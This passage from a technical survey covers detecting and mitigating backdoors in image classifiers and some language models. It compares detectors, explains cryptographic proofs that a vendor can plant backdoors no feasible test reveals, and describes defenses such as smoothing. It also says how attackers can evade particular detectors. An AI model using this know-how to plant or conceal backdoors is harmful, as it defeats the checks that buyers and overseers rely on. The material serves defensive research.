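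Labels are enough to measure how well a candidate trigger works, which suggests a partial remedy for AEVA. The tester could take the few pixels where a perturbation peaks, copy their new values onto other pictures, and count how many change to the suspected label. A high count would confirm a shared trigger using a few hundred queries. A low count would be weaker evidence against one, because the perturbation moves a picture only as far as the decision boundary and may contain just part of the trigger. Guo and colleagues don't report trying this.

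### Repairing the model or screening its inputs

A buyer who has the weights can try to remove the backdoor, usually by training the model further on clean pictures or deleting the neurons that the trigger activates. With only scores or labels, the buyer has to ask the vendor for a new model or put a filter in front of the old one.

Scores allow a filter that uses the recovered trigger. Dong and colleagues stamp this trigger on every incoming picture x and compare the model's probabilities before and after:

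D(x) = Σ_c φ(x, c) · log( φ(x, c) / φ(x', c) )

Here x' is the picture with the recovered trigger added, and c runs over all classes. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Stamping the recovered trigger on a clean picture of a horse changes the answer from "horse" to "bird", so D is large. If the picture already carries the attacker's trigger, the stamp changes the probabilities little, so D is small and the filter rejects the picture. The AUROC for separating clean and triggered pictures was 0.996 on CIFAR-10, 0.995 on GTSRB and 0.981 on the ImageNet subset.

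The same comparison would work badly with labels alone. A genuine bird and a triggered horse would both be labeled "bird" before and after the trigger is stamped on them, so the filter would have to reject every input labeled "bird". With scores, the probabilities for a genuine bird can still shift when the trigger is added.

### Where white-box detectors fail

With white-box access, a detector can also examine the weights and neuron activity without searching for a trigger. ABS looks for a small group of neurons that has learned the trigger. ANP disturbs neurons and checks for abnormal outputs. FreeEagle constructs artificial internal signals for each class and looks for classes that respond oddly. MNTD trains a classifier to recognise backdoored models from many examples.

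Popovic and colleagues collected detection rates for several of these methods. The first three columns of the table cover CIFAR-10 models. An "all classes" trigger makes the model give any picture the target label, while a "one class" trigger works only on pictures of one chosen class. The last column covers a 20-class ImageNet model with a natural trigger, which mislabels pictures of rams in a green meadow. False alarm rates were at most 5%.

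| Detector | Patch, all classes | Filter, all classes | Patch, one class | Natural trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABS | 37% | 21% | 56% | 31% |
| ANP | 90% | 77% | 62% | 10% |
| DF-TND | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| FreeEagle | 98% | 85% | 71% | 62% |
| Neural Cleanse | 90% | 13% | 7% | 0% |
| DeBackdoor (scores only) | 100% | 100% | 88% | 100% |

Most of the white-box numbers come from the FreeEagle paper, so they may favour FreeEagle, and DeBackdoor's come from its own inventors, but the differences within a row are large. Neural Cleanse finds nine patches in ten but only about one filter in eight, even though it has exact gradients for both. It uses the gradients to search for the smallest patch, so it misses most filters. It also looks for a trigger that works on all pictures, which explains why it finds only 7% of patches that affect a single class. A tester could fix the second problem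 by searching with pictures of one class at a time.

DF-TND got these zeros even though it comes from the same paper as DL-TND, which scored nearly perfectly in AEVA's comparison. DF-TND works without clean pictures, but on the 20-class ImageNet models it found 76% of the patch backdoors and 90% of the filter backdoors. A buyer therefore can't assume that a detector's accuracy on one kind of network will carry over to another, even with full access.

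In the Trojan Detection Challenge, the attackers started from clean models and trained the backdoored ones to look statistically similar. ABS failed because no small group of neurons had learned the trigger, and Neural Cleanse failed because infected labels didn't have unusually small masks. The best of the 39 entries trained a classifier on the weights of 1,000 example models. DeBackdoor outperformed it using only confidence scores. Those scores can be computed from the weights, so white-box access still provides at least as much information, but the result suggests that a thorough search for the right kind of trigger can help more than having the weights.

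DeBackdoor has the matching limitation, since it searches only for the kinds of trigger on its list. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which needs an update when a new type of attack appears. Although none of DeBackdoor's templates describes a meadow, it did detect the natural trigger in the table, presumably because training had also left the model with simpler triggers. An attacker who knows the list could try to remove those simpler triggers during training.

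More recent work still needs such assumptions. In *Lie Detector*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) propose detecting backdoors by cross-examining outsourced models. They assume that the company training a model follows the agreed procedure, although someone may have poisoned its data. A vendor who plants the backdoor by editing the weights after training would violate that assumption, and the buyer couldn't tell whether this had happened even with access to the weights.

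## Backdoors that no feasible number of queries can reveal

A vendor who controls the finished model, not just some of its training data, can hide a backdoor from every practical test that relies on queries. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this under a standard cryptographic assumption in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). The proof holds whether testers see numerical scores or only labels.

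### What the theorem guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues compare ordinary training with an attacker's version of it, which produces a model and a secret key. With the key, the attacker can slightly change any input so that the model gives a different answer. The backdoor is black-box undetectable if every efficient tester A who can only query the model satisfies

| Pr[A flags a backdoored model] − Pr[A flags a clean model] | ≤ negl(n)

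Here n is the security parameter, which sets the length of the key. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some power of n. The term negl(n) is a quantity that eventually falls below 1/nᶜ for every power c, as 2⁻ⁿ does. An efficient tester flags backdoored models practically as often as clean ones. AEVA raised false alarms on 4.6% of clean CIFAR-10 models, so it would also flag about 4.6% of such models if they carried an undetectable backdoor.

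According to the theorem, an undetectable backdoor exists for every training procedure if one-way functions exist. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, but most of modern cryptography, including digital signatures, depends on them.

The backdoored model gives the same output as the original on every input except those that only the holder of the key can produce. Finding one of these inputs without the key is as hard as forging a digital signature. Even a tester who could query both models would not find an input on which they differ. Seeing the models' scores as well as their labels would not help, because the scores are identical too.

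Intercepting triggered inputs doesn't help much either. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that someone who has seen many of them still can't make a new one. But a person who can read the model's code may be able to tell that it contains a backdoor, even if they can't trigger it. Access to the weights could therefore reveal this kind of backdoor when no feasible number of queries would.

### One pattern among 2ᵏ

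In a simpler case, suppose a model behaves normally unless k particular pixels, each counted as black or white, exactly match one secret pattern. There are 2ᵏ possible patterns, so a random query matches with probability 2⁻ᵏ, and a tester needs 2ᵏ random queries on average to find a match. The table assumes DeBackdoor's speed on CIFAR-10, about 4,800 queries a second.

| k | Average number of random queries | Time |
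|---|---|---|
| 16 (a 4×4 patch) | 65,536 | 14 seconds |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 10 days |
| 64 (an 8×8 patch) | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 120 million years |
| 128 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 2 × 10²⁷ years |

Trying each pattern only once halves these numbers. Choosing queries cleverly doesn't reduce them further, because until the first match every answer is the one a clean model would give, so the answers can't guide the next query. If the attacker picked the pattern at random, Q queries find it with probability at most Q/2ᵏ. AEVA's 18 million queries would have about a 0.4% chance of finding it at k = 32 and a one-in-a-trillion chance at k = 64.

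AEVA does not search for this kind of pattern anyway. If none of the images it queries contains the full pattern, the backdoored model returns the same labels as a clean model would, so AEVA computes the same anomaly indices for both.

AEVA can find a backdoor only if the backdoor changes the decision boundary near ordinary pictures. A patch learned from poisoned data tends to do this because the network doesn't learn an all-or-nothing rule. Even part of the patch makes "bird" more probable, so the boundary lies closer in the direction of the patch. Under the strict rule, 63 correct pixels out of 64 have no effect, so the backdoor leaves the boundary near ordinary pictures unchanged.

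### Testers who have the weights

White-box undetectability is a stronger guarantee than black-box undetectability because a tester with the complete model can run every check that a tester limited to queries can, and many others (*Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, 2026).

Goldwasser and colleagues prove this guarantee only for two simple kinds of network. The first is a random Fourier feature network, which has one hidden layer of cosine units with random weights and trains only the output layer. The attacker follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Even with all the weights and the training data, no efficient tester can tell the backdoored network from a clean one unless certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are easier than cryptographers believe. The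 second kind has one hidden layer of random ReLU units, the most common type of artificial neuron. That proof assumes that it is hard to find a sparse pattern hidden in random data.

These backdoors are easier to copy than the black-box ones. The attacker triggers the Fourier version by making the same change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can apply the same change to other inputs.

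*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proofs need a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. The CIFAR-10 classifiers in AEVA's experiments have many layers, and training changes all of them. A 2024 result by Kalavasis and co-authors extends white-box undetectability to general neural networks and language models. It uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two with the same behaviour. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* notes that this technique is still impractical.

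*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies a still stronger, statistical form of white-box undetectability. In general, a statistical guarantee doesn't depend on any problem being hard to compute, so unlimited computing power wouldn't help a tester.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes earlier work on language models with a backdoor that no efficient tester can activate, even with access to the weights. That construction doesn't achieve full white-box undetectability, so someone inspecting the model might still find signs of the backdoor.

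### Detecting an attack of unknown kind

The cryptographic proofs concern an attacker who controls the whole model. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) study an attacker who only replaces part of the training data. The detector gets the trained weights and some clean samples, and must decide whether the training data contained backdoored samples. Pichler and colleagues ask whether one detector can keep its error rate at or below α for every combination of clean data and attack. They require only that the clean and backdoored distributions overlap by at most a small amount, β.

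Their Theorem 1 gives the minimum number N of training samples for such a detector. When the number |X| of possible samples is large, the bound is approximately

N ≥ √( β · |X| · log(1/(2α)) )

CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so |X|, the number of possible pictures, is 256³⁰⁷². With α = 0.1 and β = 0.001, N would have to be at least 10³⁶⁹⁷, but the CIFAR-10 training set has only 50,000 pictures. If the number of possible samples is infinite, no detector can guarantee doing better than a coin flip. The bound applies even if the detector has the training data and knows the exact distribution of clean samples, so the difficulty doesn't come from label-only access.

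Detection is possible when the data can take few values. Theorem 2 implies that if the data can take only ten values and the attacker replaces a tenth of them, about 26,500 training samples are enough for detection with a 10% error rate. The detector also needs to know the clean distribution. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements, Theorem 1 requires only about ten samples, so it doesn't rule out detection.

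The impossibility result requires a detector to handle every possible attack, so the attacker can choose the one that a given detector handles worst. Pichler and colleagues demonstrate this on artificial data with a detector that projects each sample onto a line and checks whether the projected values have the expected distribution. Using knowledge of that line, an attacker moved half of the 150 samples and flipped their labels without changing the distribution. The check therefore found nothing unusual, although the attack had changed the trained classifier's decisions.

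Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector must make assumptions about the attack, and they accept that detection can work in specific cases. AEVA assumes a small trigger and few infected labels, so its results don't contradict the theorem. Pichler and colleagues also criticise researchers for evaluating most defences only on backdoored models, without measuring a false alarm rate. This criticism doesn't apply to AEVA, which Guo and colleagues also tested on clean models.

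### Examining one suspicious input

A defender who has the triggering input is in a better position. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, analyse this case as a game:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from a known class. Each function labels every input 0 or 1.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
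3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

The trigger must be chosen at random, because if the attacker could choose x*, the original and backdoored functions could swap roles and the defender could not tell which one was backdoored.

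With unlimited computing time, the best confidence a defender can guarantee is

max( ½, 1 − Θ(V·ε) )

V is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension of the class, the largest number of inputs that its functions can label in every possible way. Θ means "up to a constant factor". A defender can therefore succeed if ε is much smaller than 1/V.

In the proof, the defender draws random inputs, labels them with the suspect model, learns a new function from them, and uses it to predict the label of the suspicious input. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if the majority prediction differs from the model's label. This works because a small sample will probably miss the few inputs where f* differs from f. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 200,000 inputs misses all of them at least four times in five. With that ε and V = 1,000, the proof limits the chance of error to about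 1.5%. For V = 10 million, the same guarantee requires an ε of one in ten billion.

Christiano and colleagues give the defender the full description of the model, but this strategy uses only the model's labels, so a tester with hard-label access could in principle run it, given enough ordinary inputs and a suitable learning method. The strategy doesn't contradict the black-box theorem, because the defender already has the trigger and only has to recognise it.

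The strategy takes exponential time in general, but it is efficient for any class of functions that can be learned efficiently. Christiano and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than random guessing for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, a class that covers almost any practical program. This holds even if the defender has both the program and the triggering input.

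Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree sorts an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, and if all inputs are equally likely, a branch that ends after 20 questions receives about one input in a million. A backdoor that changes the answer for very few inputs must involve a long branch, so the defender can reject any input that follows one. This takes a single evaluation of the tree, but the defender has to see which branch the input follows, and the label alone doesn't show that.

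### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer may be able to make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse smoothing, which replaces the model's answer with the average answer over many noisy copies of the input. For numerical outputs between −1 and 1, they prove that the smoothed model h̃ satisfies

|h̃(x) − h̃(x')| ≤ (3.84/σ) · ‖x − x'‖

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each input value. The bound holds for any model, however malicious. About 740 noisy copies are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

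This guarantee is too weak for a visible patch. Outputs cannot differ by more than 2, so the bound is informative only below 2. A white 4×4 square on a mid-grey background changes the picture by a Euclidean distance of 3.5, so σ would have to be above 6.7 to bring the bound below 2. With pixel values between 0 and 1, that much noise would hide the picture. Smoothing may work better in practice than the bound suggests, but an attacker who knows σ can plan for larger changes.

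Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) also object, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, that an attacker who targets one input can corrupt the model's answers in the whole region around it, with hardly any effect on overall accuracy. All the noisy copies of that input then get the wrong answer too. Their method avoids this by querying the model far from the input of interest.

They explain the idea with a program that adds numbers modulo 100 but is wrong on a random 15% of questions, perhaps including 3 + 4. To find 3 + 4 without asking for it directly, the user picks a random number, say 58, and asks for 3 + 58 and 4 − 58. The program returns 61 and 46, and the user then asks for their sum, which is 7. Each of the three answers has at most a 15% chance of being wrong, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. A majority vote over many random numbers is almost certain to be right.

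Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues apply this to models whose correct answers are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. Their method calculates the answer for a given input from the model's outputs at random points, each of which looks like an ordinary input. An attacker can't corrupt many such points without lowering the model's accuracy. For another group of functions, including shallow decision trees, the researchers can produce an entire clean model. All these methods need only queries, but those for linear and polynomial functions use numerical outputs rather than labels.

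The assumptions are about the true answers, not the model, so a malicious vendor can't violate them. But nobody has shown that a label such as "bird" is close to a low-degree polynomial in the pixel values, and the method offers no guarantee for photographs unless something similar holds. The method's inventors call their results preliminary evidence that such techniques could work on real models.

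Training the model further does not reliably remove a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network so that it computes the same function but gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. A buyer who tried to train it would presumably notice that the weights had not changed, but the backdoor would remain. The researchers also suggest making the vendor prove that it followed the agreed training procedure, including the choice of random numbers. This would take the vendor much more work than ordinary training, and it is hard to apply when the buyer relies on the vendor to design the procedure.

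### Proofs and trained backdoors

Most backdoors in experiments are much simpler than the ones in the proofs. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) describes the traditional trigger as a fixed pattern that a network can easily learn, with no guarantee that it is undetectable. AEVA detected most backdoors of this kind when the patch was small. The black-box theorem is consistent with those results because it shows that an attacker can build an undetectable backdoor, not that poisoned training data will produce one. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues expect that backdoors made by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of white-box undetectability.

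Nor do the proofs explain why AEVA missed WaNet's warps. DeBackdoor found them using scores, so they are not black-box undetectable.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues think their black-box backdoor is simple enough to be a practical attack, and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* reports that later work has extended it to image classifiers. A vendor who delivers a sealed program could use such a backdoor without making the code look natural, because the buyer never sees it.

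*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* notes that some newer constructions claimed to be undetectable have only evaded a selection of existing defences, without a proof that covers others. A new detector could still find those backdoors.
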